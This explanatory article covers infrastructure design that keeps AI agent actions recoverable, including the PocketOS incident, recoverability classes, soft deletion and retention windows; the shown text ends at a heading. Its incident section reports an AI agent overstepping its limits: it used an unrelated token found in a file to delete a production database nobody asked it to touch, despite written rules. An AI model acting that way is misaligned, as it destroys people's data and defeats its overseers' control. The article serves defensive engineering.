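# Designing infrastructure so that no single AI action is unrecoverable

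## Agents with access to live systems, and one database deletion

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands or calling software tools, with little or no human input at each step. Many companies now let agents work on systems that hold their customers' records, and some of those agents have deleted databases and files that people needed. Developers can try to make such mistakes rarer by training better models or writing stricter instructions. Engineers can also design infrastructure so that no single AI action is unrecoverable. They assume that an agent will eventually send the wrong command, and they set up the surrounding systems so that somebody can still get the data back.

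Most methods for keeping AI actions recoverable are older than AI agents. Cloud companies keep deleted data for some days before destroying it. Administrators keep backups where ordinary commands cannot reach them, limit what each credential can access, and require a delay or a second person's approval before a dangerous command runs. Agents strain these methods in a new way because they act quickly and often, and tend to bypass the screens and warnings built for people.

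### How an agent acts on a system

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer connects it to a program that sends it a task and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is one request to a program or service, such as a request to run a command, read a file or query a database. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces the next tool call, and the loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. Depending on its settings, the program may carry out a call automatically or wait for a person to approve it first.

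Software usually communicates with an outside company's service through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the service accepts from other programs. Before acting on a request, the service checks a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves that the caller may act. A token is only a string of characters, so a person, a script or an agent that came across it in a file can use it. The request looks the same in each case and does not include the reasons for it.

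Software companies usually run at least two copies of their product. Production is the live system that customers use. Staging is a test copy where developers try out changes before release and where breakage does little harm. Separating the two is important when agents have access, because a credential that works in both lets a mistake made during staging work affect production.

Companies also keep several kinds of copies of their data. A backup is any copy that can be used to restore lost data. A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment. It is often kept on the same storage as the original, so taking one is quick and uses few resources. A replica is a second running copy that receives every change within moments, so that it can take over if a machine fails. It doesn't protect against a command that empties a table, because it receives that change too.

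Engineers judge backups by two numbers, the recovery point and the recovery time. The recovery point is the age of the newest usable copy when the data is lost, and so the amount of recent work that is gone for good. A company that copies its database at 3 a.m. every day and loses it at 3 p.m. loses twelve hours of work, and at worst it could lose almost a full day's. The recovery time is how long restoring takes. The hosting company Railway, in its database guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, advises customers to find their real values by practising a restore and timing it, on the grounds that a backup nobody has restored is unverified.

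### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it kept its database with Railway on a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk that holds a program's data permanently. Its developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent deleted the volume. The account below comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that the founder, Jer Crane, published on X the next day.

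The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and Crane writes that nothing in Railway's token sign-up flow had warned the company that it could also delete production data. The agent sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, which accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, in nine seconds by Crane's count.

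Railway's account of these steps agrees with Crane's. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API honored the request as it would one from any script. Abdelwahab adds that the token had account-wide access, the broadest Railway offers.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's explanation afterward. When Crane asked it why it had carried out the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as a confession, because models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation,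 and they tend to appease the user. The text is therefore weak evidence of what led to the tool call. It seems well established that both Cursor's own instructions to the model and PocketOS's project settings contained written rules against destructive commands, and that the agent sent the request anyway. Crane concluded that such instructions are advisory and that enforcement has to sit in the API and the token system.

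### Two accounts of the backups

Crane reported that the deletion also erased the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could recover, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that used PocketOS, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had joined in the past three months were missing from PocketOS's database, but the payment system continued to bill them. Crane wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

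On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the data was restored thirty minutes after the two made contact (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back.

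According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps two kinds of backup. Customers can schedule their own, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has scheduled any, in case a machine or data center fails. The agent's request set off a cascading delete, which removed the volume's record and the records that depended on it. This made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. Neither Abdelwahab's post nor Cooper's statement to ABC specifies which kind of backup Railway's staff used for the restoration.

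The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Railway had a backup that its staff could see and use but Crane could not. That backup was no help to a rental office on Saturday morning. PocketOS at first faced a recovery point of three months. Railway's intervention brought the loss close to zero, with a recovery time of about two days. The thirty-minute figure is accurate but excludes the wait beforehand. It is also slightly unclear when the thirty minutes began, since Crane had tagged Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes an early reply from him.

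Crane's complaint about the design also holds despite the recovery. Railway warns on its *Backups* reference page that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In its Postgres guide, it warns that if someone deletes the volume or the whole project, only copies the customer has exported elsewhere will survive. A customer who plans by these pages cannot count on the disaster backups.

### A grace period on one route only

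Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake in its dashboard, where customers had 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, describes the process. Railway's server first checked that the user was an administrator and asked for a second login factor if the user had set one up. It then marked the volume for deletion, emailed the project's administrators and waited. If someone canceled in time, Railway restored the volume; otherwise, it destroyed the volume.

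However, in the code that Abdelwahab published, the deletion is delayed only if the calling program requests a delay and includes the details of who made the change. The agent's API request took effect immediately. Cooper told ABC that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint" (an endpoint is an address at which an API accepts a particular request) that lacked the delay.

Railway's staff knew of the difference and had explained it to a customer eleven days earlier, although the phrase suggests a forgotten part of the system. On 13 April, a user's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The user deleted one of them through the same API request, but picked the wrong one. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked on Railway's support forum whether any copy survived. An employee answered that the API deletes immediately and permanently, that the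 documentation said so, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The public exchange ends there, with no restoration. The employee did not mention disaster backups, which proved very important for PocketOS two weeks later.

The user in that thread describes an ordinary human slip, and nothing in it points to an agent. The weakness was in the API, and anyone with a valid token could trigger it by accident. The API carried out requests immediately because scripts that build and release software without supervision depend on that behavior, which Abdelwahab describes as the contract on which Railway's API had always worked. This was tolerable while people mostly clicked through an interface and API calls came mostly from well-tested scripts. An agent calls the API as scripts do but improvises as a person does, so it got the scripts' power to act immediately without the protections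 people had.

### What Railway changed

Railway closed the gap within days. As of 1 May, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, volume deletions through the API are also delayed by 48 hours. Abdelwahab reported that Railway had also added a delay before backups are deleted, so they no longer disappear from view with the volume. In mid-May the company added Postgres point-in-time recovery, which lets a customer restore a database to any moment within about a four-week window. In August Railway (2026) began letting customers restore a storage bucket, a container for files, while its deletion is pending. Before then, they could not cancel such a deletion from the dashboard.

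The new delay works, but it can confuse users. In August a user who had repeated a deletion several times complained that Railway's API kept reporting the volume as deleted while it stayed in the list. The volume was in its 48-hour window, and a restoration link had been sent by email. After Railway explained this, meirelon pointed out in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the success message does not mention the window, and that a volume no longer attached to any service does not appear in the dashboard, where a user would look to cancel the deletion. An agent checking whether its own command had succeeded would see the same contradiction.

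Deleting a volume starts the 48-hour delay, but wiping its contents does not, according to a Railway reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*. When another customer found the tables of a live database empty in September, Railway replied in *Volume data loss* that the volume was healthy, the damage had happened inside the database, and it had no automatic snapshots to offer. An agent with a database password can do the same kind of damage without deleting the volume.

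Railway also promised to look again at how customers choose tokens. Railway's *Public API*, the company's current reference, lists four kinds.

| Token | What it reaches | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts |
| Workspace token | One workspace, the shared area of a team | A team's automation |
| Project token | One environment, such as staging, in one project | Releasing software |
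| OAuth token | Whatever the user approved for an outside application | Applications acting for a user |

Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope had existed but the token page had failed to make the choice obvious. Railway is right about environments, since a project token for staging would not have given access to production. But PocketOS wanted its token for managing custom domains, which normally belong to the live product, so a project token for that job would have been a production token. The first three kinds of token limit where a token works but not what its holder may do there, so Crane's criticism about operations stands. In a forum thread mariocodesforfun opened about read-only access, another user asked for a read-only token as some reassurance when working with AI agents. The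 advice there was that a token inherits the permissions of the user who creates it, so a team can partly limit a token by creating it from an account with few rights.

Cooper had also pointed to Railway's Guardrails product as topical after the incident. It lets a company's administrators forbid certain actions across all projects. In July, Railway's *Guardrails* listed three such policies, none of them about deletion. They covered public web addresses, public network connections and the sources from which members may release software.

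### What would have made the call harmless

Crane anticipated the objection that PocketOS should have used a better model, and answered that it was using the best one on sale. Models have improved considerably since, but similar accidents have continued. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. A lower error rate is worth having, but errors will still occur, so we also need to ask which property of the infrastructure would have made the same action harmless.

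Several safeguards might have prevented or limited the damage to PocketOS, even if the agent had behaved the same way. If Railway's API had kept the 48-hour window, the agent's request would have caused an outage and triggered an email, and Crane, who noticed within minutes, could have canceled the deletion himself. If the token had only allowed changes to domains, the API would have rejected the request. With a recent copy stored outside Railway, PocketOS could have rebuilt its database that afternoon, though it would have lost any changes made since the copy. And if Railway had required confirmation by text message or email, as Crane later demanded, someone could have refused the deletion, provided that the agent could not read and answer the message.

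A grace period doesn't help if nobody notices in time, and a narrow token doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions it must still include. But each of the four remedies would have worked without any improvement in the agent's judgment. PocketOS had none of them that Friday. Its data survived because Railway kept copies that the customer could neither see nor restore. PocketOS got the data back about two days later, after its founder had reached Railway's chief executive.

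## What makes an action recoverable

Railway's staff could undo the deletion at PocketOS, but Jer Crane could not, and the recovery on Sunday came too late for Saturday's rental customers. Whether an action is recoverable therefore depends not only on the command but also on who is trying to undo it, how soon they need the result, and how much of the world they have to restore.

An action is *recoverable* if someone authorized to restore the earlier state can do so in time, without destroying later work. It is *compensable* if nobody can undo it exactly but a further action can make up for it with a known, limited loss, as when an airline cancels a booking and keeps a fee. It is *irreversible* if nobody can undo its effects or compensate for them, and disclosing a secret is the usual example. The same command can fall into any of the three categories. Deleting a file is recoverable while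 a colleague has a copy, compensable if someone can retype the contents in an afternoon, and irreversible if the file held the only measurements of a past event.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

A detailed attempt to write such conditions down for AI agents comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?* They set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

- The earlier state exists in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
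- The actor can already write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log, which lists who changed what, may meet the requirement for a full record but not the other two. PocketOS also failed those two, because neither the agent nor Crane could restore the data from Railway's copy, and the rental businesses had already acted on the loss.

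The requirement about the actor is stricter than the definition above, under which it is enough that someone with authority can restore the data. The stricter version is appropriate for deciding whether an agent may act without asking. But to get its data back, a company only needs a person who has the power to restore it and answers in time. Giving the agent that power can also be risky, since an account that can restore backups can often delete them too.

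### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi build five classes, R0 to R4, from these requirements. Most of the examples below come from tools they tested. Several involve Git, a program that records the history of a project's files as a series of saved versions called commits.

| Class | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | A database query that only reads |
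| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Saving a commit in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which someone can remove again, though a trace may remain |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials or availability also belong here | Clearing Git's index, the set of changes chosen for the next commit |
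| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or destruction that nobody can repair or compensate | Overwriting database rows without a saved copy; sending a message to outsiders |

A class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so the scheme doesn't cover malfunctioning tools. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

An engineer can move an action to a safer class by changing the system around it. Overwriting rows is R4 by default, but the same call can count as R1 if the software first saves the old values and confirms the copy exists. If the copy fails, the call remains R4. Nothing comparable works for disclosure, because saving a copy of a private file doesn't remove what an outsider has learned from it.

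The labels are judgments, and reviewers may well disagree about them. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft labels for a registry of 536 tools. Sufi was the only reviewer and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 kept their draft class and 67 moved to a more severe one. The draft had called 31 of the reviewed tools restorable, and Sufi agreed about one. Much of the disagreement concerned whether an outsider might observe the change and who would have to carry out the recovery, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

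Recoverability can also be a matter of degree. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each proposed action a score from 0 to 1, using rules that a person writes in advance for each tool:

- An action with an exact inverse scores *w*, the rule-writer's confidence in the rule.
- An action that people can reverse only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds at that moment, and 0 otherwise.
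- A compensable action scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is a number fixed in advance for a cost such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and in the main experiments the software blocked anything that scored below 0.80. For example, if the confidence is 1 and a booking's cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.3, the booking scores 0.7 and the agent isn't allowed to make it. The condition in the second rule makes the score depend on the current state. If an airline allows free cancellation for one day, the same booking is reversible that day but costs money to cancel the next. The scores are only as reliable as the rules, and Kang and colleagues describe the undo plan behind each score as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed.

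### The agent's memory and the outside world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's "epistemic" state from the state of the world. The epistemic state is the text the model works from, including its instructions, earlier reasoning and tool results. A program can always roll this back by cutting the text off at an earlier point. The world state is everything the agent has changed outside itself, and a program can roll back only some of those changes.

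Computer scientists working on crash recovery also had to separate what can be rolled back from what can't. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines the outside world as all the input and output devices that cannot roll back. For example, restarting a program from an earlier point doesn't remove the ink a printer has already put on the page.

Problems arise when the result a tool call returns to the agent doesn't match what the call did to remote data. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from failures, distinguishes the two and includes a failure that occurs between them, in which a remote service makes the change but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives an error although the action succeeded. If it tries again, it may charge a customer twice. Rolling back the agent's memory to a point before the call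 would make this worse, because the agent would have no record of having made the request.

Restoring a saved checkpoint of an agent does not necessarily undo the effects of its actions. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Task-State Governance*, writing that "a checkpoint is not time travel". When a user asks for a rollback in the interface they built, a preview marks the effects that the software cannot automatically compensate for.

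Zhai and colleagues use this split to argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a user changes the instructions halfway through a task, conflicting actions that were exactly reversible require only the work of reversing them. Compensable ones cause some loss that no algorithm can avoid, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions in full. The proof follows directly from how they define the classes, so it is closer to a restatement than a discovery, but the practical consequence is sound. A more capable model may choose better actions, but it cannot recall an email that has arrived. Reducing those losses requires different tools or leaving the irreversible steps until last.

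They call actions that leave the world unchanged "idempotent", but their formal condition is only that performing an action twice has the same effect as performing it once. Reading a file meets this condition, but so does deleting one, which does change the world. Programmers often use the word in this wider sense, so an API request described as idempotent is safe to repeat but may still be disastrous the first time.

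### How long an action stays recoverable

A recoverable action stays so only while the old data exists. Companies usually keep a deleted item or an old copy for a fixed retention window and then purge it. Recovery through that copy therefore requires:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to restore < retention window**

The times to notice, decide and restore run one after another from the moment of the damage. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers protect data, describes a case from 2012. On 6 February a rewritten program for purging deleted audio ran for the first time on Google Music. A bug made it remove about 600,000 audio references that it should have kept. On 6 March a user reported that tracks were being skipped. By 8 March engineers had found the responsible program, measured the damage and started to recall backup tapes. On 13 March,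 436,223 tracks were available again. Noticing took 29 days, deciding 2 and restoring 5, for a total of 36. A 30-day window would have closed before the restoration finished, while a 45-day window would have left nine days to spare.

No window would have helped with the other 161,000 or so tracks, because the bug had deleted them before any backup ran. Google replaced most of them from the store's own copies and had users' devices upload the rest again over more than a week.

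Google reports that users or staff detect the majority of account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days, and considers the case for a window longer than 60 days weak. But not all problems are found that quickly. In a study of 19 recovery efforts at Google, the hardest involved slow corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live. A program that deletes ten rows a minute may go unnoticed for longer than one that empties a database at once.

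With scheduled backups, the last clean copy may be one interval old when the damage happens, so daily copies kept for 30 days can leave only 29 days to restore the data. But the restoration can finish after the window closes if someone can stop the purge first. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way, since someone only has to cancel the deletion within that time.

"Time to decide" also includes the time it takes to find someone who can decide. At PocketOS, that search took most of the two days before the restoration. If Railway had kept the surviving backup for only 48 hours, there would have been almost no time to spare.

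Restoring data can come too late to be useful well before the retention window closes. CMS's *IS 0410 DR Capability Considerations*, guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare, uses the term *maximum tolerable downtime* for the total outage that a system's owner is willing to accept, and it counts the time needed to verify the system or its data. The time to notice, decide, restore and verify must therefore also add up to less than the tolerable downtime. Google takes 24 hours as a starting point for its office applications, but a rental office with customers at the counter has far less time.

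### Experiments with undo

People usually keep working while a restoration is pending, and putting the old state back can destroy what they have added since. The three requirements for exact restoration do not cover this problem. Waghmare and Sufi tested it on a small scale with files, Git, a database and web browsers.

In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file and, in some cases, another writer then changed it again. The experiment included four test files that differed in character set and line endings, and three methods of undoing the agent's edit. The simplest method restored the whole file as it was before the edit. A more cautious one did so only if nobody had changed the file since. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved original to tell the agent's changes from later ones and removed only the agent's. Each cell below gives the result for all four files.

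| After the agent's edit | Restore whole file | Restore only if untouched | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Later edit to a separate paragraph | Later edit erased | File left as it was | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later edit erased | File left as it was | File left as it was |

Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. Merging preserved that work automatically when the edits didn't overlap; when they did, a person had to resolve the file. In another set of cases, the software could not save a copy beforehand, so it did not apply the agent's edit.

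For Git and the database, Waghmare and Sufi tested six existing tools in 16 situations, with two sets of test data each, making 32 observations. To undo a Git commit, they used a soft reset, which moves the project's history back one commit without touching the files. This restored everything they measured after an ordinary commit, but not after a commit that completed a merge, the joining of two lines of work. In both merge tests, the reset restored the history, the index and the files, but not the markers that record a merge in progress. Without those markers, the next commit would look like ordinary work and lose its link to the other branch.

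The same command failed in a simpler way when a colleague had committed something after the agent. It undid "the last commit", which removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the newest prevented this, but when it wasn't, someone else had to do the undo.

The database tests used SQLite, a small database program that many applications include. An agent's tool created a table, and the obvious way to undo this was to drop the table, which deletes it and its contents. That worked for a plain table. For a table that numbers its rows automatically, it left behind an empty internal table, which was harmless but made the result compensable rather than exact. When someone had added a row to the new table before the undo, dropping the table destroyed that row in both tests.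 The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the states before the action and after the undo would have passed.

Changes to existing rows were harder to undo because the tool committed them before it returned its answer, so a later rollback command had no effect. Saving the old values beforehand solved most of this. A reverse update could then restore each row that still held the agent's value, without affecting edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the update left the newer value in place.

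The browser experiment concerned an action that hardly looks destructive. An agent closes a tab in which a person has typed a draft. Reopening the tab gave these results, with two drafts per cell and one repetition:

| How the page held the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Restored | Restored | Lost |
| Text box, saved in storage tied to the tab | Restored | Restored | Lost |
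| Text box, saved on the computer at every change | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Text box, saved on the computer after the first edit only | Restored | Restored | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

How the page was reopened mattered as much as which browser was used. In all three browsers, opening the address afresh instead of reopening the closed tab brought back only text saved on the computer. A single recoverability label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in some cases. The differences between browsers may partly reflect the set-up, since Safari ran on a normal desktop and the other two ran without a visible window.

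All of this is evidence that particular failures exist, but it gives little indication of how common they are. Waghmare and Sufi used synthetic files and chose situations to test specific claims. The variants of a test file are not independent samples, so "four out of four" is closer to one finding than to four. The later edits also came one at a time, whereas on a live system someone may be writing during the restoration. The merging and checking code was part of the experiment, so a company that adopts the classes would have to supply its own.

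### Hard cases

If an agent posts a public message and someone deletes it an hour later, the people who read it still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any intended delivery to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They are more lenient when a change merely triggers a notification, classifying it by the change itself, but they acknowledge that the distinction needs clearer guidance.

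Other researchers define recoverable actions differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Yang and colleagues say the same of a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation. Under Kang and colleagues' rules, however, an outside effect scores zero. Which view fits depends more on the content of the message than on the fact that it was sent. A wrong meeting time can be corrected with one more email, provided that the recipient reads it before setting out. If the email contained a list of customers' addresses, there is no known limit to what correcting the mistake would take.

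This disagreement also affects the statistics. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through its API, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Counting routine emails as compensable would lower the figure. Identifying deletions that had no backup might raise it, but the Claude model that classified the calls processed each one in isolation, with little information about the customers' systems. Some of the calls may have been simulations, and the sample gives extra weight to agents that make many small calls, such as repeated file edits. The percentage is a rough indication for late 2025 and early 2026.

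Whether a payment can be undone depends partly on who is trying to undo it. A shop that charged a customer by mistake can send the money back itself, but a company that paid the wrong supplier depends on the supplier to return it. Zhai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both treat a settled payment as irreversible, which fits the company's situation better than the shop's. Waghmare and Sufi point out that even a prompt refund may not repair all the harm, because the payment's other consequences may not be limited. If the mistaken charge emptied the customer's account and the rent payment failed, the refund covers only part of the harm. A payment is compensable when someone is obliged to return the money and the remaining harm is known and small.

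When a password leaks, nobody can make an outsider forget it, but it becomes useless once it has been replaced everywhere it worked. Replacing it prevents further access but doesn't undo the disclosure of anything the outsider has already read or copied. Access logs may at best show how much that was. Replacing the password is also risky, because any program still using the old one stops working. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to credentials in R3 for such reasons.

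Google describes an email provider that lost access to its users' mail. For ten days the users relied on temporary accounts and expected to return. The provider then announced that their old messages and contacts were gone for good. Several days later it found that it could restore them, but by then users had settled into their temporary accounts or opened new ones elsewhere. The provider had a full record, the authority to write it back, and time left in the retention window, but it had exceeded the tolerable downtime. Google regards data that users cannot reach for that long as effectively the same as no data at all.

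## Soft deletion: deleted data kept for a fixed time

Restoring lost data requires a copy, and keeping the original is often the cheapest way to have one. With soft deletion, a service marks data as deleted and hides it immediately, but keeps it restorable for a fixed time. A mistaken deletion still causes an outage because users lose access to the data, but the outage helps because people tend to notice it while the data can still be restored.

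### The steps of a soft deletion

Google publishes numbered design rules for APIs. Rule AIP-164, Google's *Soft delete*, sets out the parts of the mechanism:

1. The delete call leaves the data in place and records two times on it: when the deletion happened and when the service will purge the data. The service then returns the updated record to the caller.
2. Ordinary requests for a list of items skip the deleted one, unless the caller asks to see deleted items. A request for that item by name still returns it, with its mark.
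3. An undelete call makes the item live again.
4. If nobody undeletes the item, the service purges it after the window. The rule gives 30 days as an example. It also allows users to set the date themselves or the service to keep deleted items indefinitely, and asks every service to document its choice.

Unlike the success message from Railway's API, the returned record includes the purge time, so an agent that checks its own work can see that the item is hidden and how long it can still be restored.

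In April 2026, Google added an optional call named Expunge, which destroys an item immediately. It works on live items as well as soft-deleted ones, so a single call can skip the retention window. The rule therefore requires services to use separate permissions for Expunge and ordinary deletion. An agent that has only the ordinary permission can then delete the wrong item without destroying it.

Soft deletion may push agents toward the dangerous purge call. A soft-deleted item keeps its identifier, so nobody can create a new item with that identifier until the old one is gone. An agent that tries to delete and recreate an item will get an error, and purging the old copy is an obvious way around it.

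### Trash, soft deletion and lazy deletion

Several layers of software can each keep deleted data for a while. Google's 2016 chapter on data integrity distinguishes three of them by who controls restoration and whose mistakes they protect against.

| Layer | Who can restore the data | Mistakes it mainly catches | Mistakes it catches as a second defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash folder | The user | The user's | None |
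| Soft deletion by the application | The application's administrators or support staff | Those of the application's developers | The user's |
| Lazy deletion by the storage provider | The provider | Those of the provider's own developers | Those of its customers' developers |

The layers can run one after another. In Google's most popular office applications, emptying the trash starts a soft deletion, so support staff can still restore a file that the user can no longer see. In lazy deletion, which happens further down, the provider immediately makes the data inaccessible to the application but keeps it for up to a few weeks.

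An AI agent can occupy more than one of these positions. When it tidies someone's mailbox, it acts as a user, and messages it deletes by mistake can be recovered from the trash folder until it empties the trash. When it writes and runs a cleanup script, it acts as a developer, and a trash folder doesn't help if the script deletes data directly from the underlying database. When it calls a cloud company's API with its employer's credential, it acts as a customer's developer. If the API has no undelete call, only the provider can reverse the deletion.

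Google found version histories useful for repairing corrupted data but of little use in most accidental deletions, because some of them delete an item's earlier versions along with the item.

### How often developers get deletion wrong

In Google's study of 19 recovery efforts, the most common cause of user-visible data loss was software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The most damaging sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code they didn't know well, especially batch-processing programs. Google therefore recommends building soft deletion into the storage API, so that new code can't easily bypass it.

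Facebook measured how often its developers made such mistakes. On a social network, deleting one record should delete some connected records and spare others. Deleting a group should remove the posts in it, but deleting a comment should not remove someone else's photo that the comment links to. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that requires developers to declare, for every type of link between records, whether deleting one record should also delete the record it links to.

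When the declaration was optional, developers mostly forgot to handle deletion. Between April and July 2019, 40 Instagram developers added 70 types of link and handled deletion for only 14 of them, or 20%. Developers did much better when the system required the declaration. Over four days in June 2019, 129 developers made 334 of these declarations, and a privacy engineer who reviewed them found eight wrong, a precision of 97.6%. Some of the mistakes would have kept data that users had deleted, and others would have deleted data that users wanted.

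A precision of 97.6% still meant about two wrong declarations a day at Facebook's rate of development. Each one applies whenever anyone deletes a record of that type, so it is more serious than a single mistaken command. A person or agent may make no mistake in sending a deletion and still destroy far more than intended.

For 90 days, DELF keeps a restoration log, which is an ordered copy of everything a deletion removes. This is a variant of soft deletion in which the data leaves the live database but a hidden copy survives elsewhere. Engineers used these logs to recover from 21 incidents between February and December 2019. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues describe two of these incidents in detail, along with an earlier loss and a loss that the logs could not repair.

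| What was lost | Time until someone noticed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of videos, before Facebook used restoration logs for them (2018) | 100 days | 70 days of work by more than ten teams, with some data lost for good |
| About 100 million records of users' devices (April 2019) | Same day | 12 hours, two engineers |
| About 17,000 Instagram photos (October 2019) | Within 10 days | About 10 days, two engineers |
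| Videos that a faulty program selected for deletion | 2 years | Significant permanent loss, since the logs had expired |

In the Instagram case, a cascade deleted photos that no one involved expected it to delete. Developers reused a type of link that had tied a discussion thread to the photo posted in it, so that deleting the thread deleted the photo. In the new feature, the thread belonged to a person who was sharing someone else's photo. Anyone who shared a popular photo and then deleted the share also deleted the original.

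Comparing the first two rows somewhat overstates the benefit of the logs, because the data differed too. Each video was stored as many pieces in separate systems, and after the deletion nothing linked them. But a restoration log records those links, so it would still have removed much of the work of restoring the videos.

### Choosing the window

Google's chapter lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common windows, and its doubts about longer ones rest on the company's experience up to 2016. Two of the four Facebook cases in the table went unnoticed for more than 60 days, and only those two ended in permanent loss. Four selected incidents cannot establish how common late discoveries are, but they show that a window chosen to cover most problems can miss some of the worst.

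More recent policies combine a short recovery period for users with longer backup storage that they mostly can't use. Google now tells users that complete deletion generally takes about two months, often including a recovery period of up to a month, and that encrypted backups may keep the data for up to six months. Google Cloud's *Data deletion on GCP* says those backups are for natural disasters and catastrophic events, so a customer who deletes the wrong file should not count on them.

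Google Cloud Storage keeps deleted files for seven days by default. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, the company turned this on for all new and existing buckets in March 2024 because accidental and malicious deletion were among customers' top concerns about their data. Customers can extend the period to 90 days or turn the feature off.

Seven days is shorter than it sounds for a large collection, because the time to notice, decide and restore must all fit inside it. Google Cloud gives an approximate restoration rate of 10 million objects (stored files) an hour. For a bucket of a billion objects:

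- Restoring takes 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 hours.
- The window lasts 7 × 24 = 168 hours.
- That leaves 168 − 100 = 68 hours to notice the loss and decide what to do.

If an agent empties such a bucket at 6 p.m. on a Friday, someone has to start restoring it by 2 p.m. on Monday. Restoring a bucket of 10 million objects takes only an hour, so someone has almost the whole week to start. Google Cloud therefore advises a longer retention window for very large buckets.

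Customers must choose the retention window in advance. According to Google Cloud's current documentation, a new window applies only to objects deleted after the change, so an administrator who discovers a loss on the sixth day can't keep the deleted objects longer by extending the window to 90 days. The same rule prevents an agent from shortening the window for objects it has already deleted.

Railway's 48-hour window leaves even less time to recover deleted data. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, posted in May 2026, gcerdas16 (2026) asked for help restoring a client's online shop after accidentally deleting its project some days earlier. An employee replied that Railway had emailed a restoration link at the time, but that the project could no longer be recovered and the company kept no snapshots beyond the window. A two-day window can expire over a weekend, and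 an emailed link helps only if the account's owner reads the email in time.

Restoration can also bring back less than the deletion removed. When a customer restores a deleted Google Cloud bucket through the command-line tool or the API, it comes back without live objects, which the customer must restore separately. Soft deletion also doesn't preserve the access permissions set on certain folders, so an administrator may have to recreate them before anyone can reach the files. If a restored object replaces a live one with the same name, the replaced object normally remains available as an older version or a soft-deleted copy, so restoring old data is less likely to destroy newer work.

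### Losses that soft deletion misses

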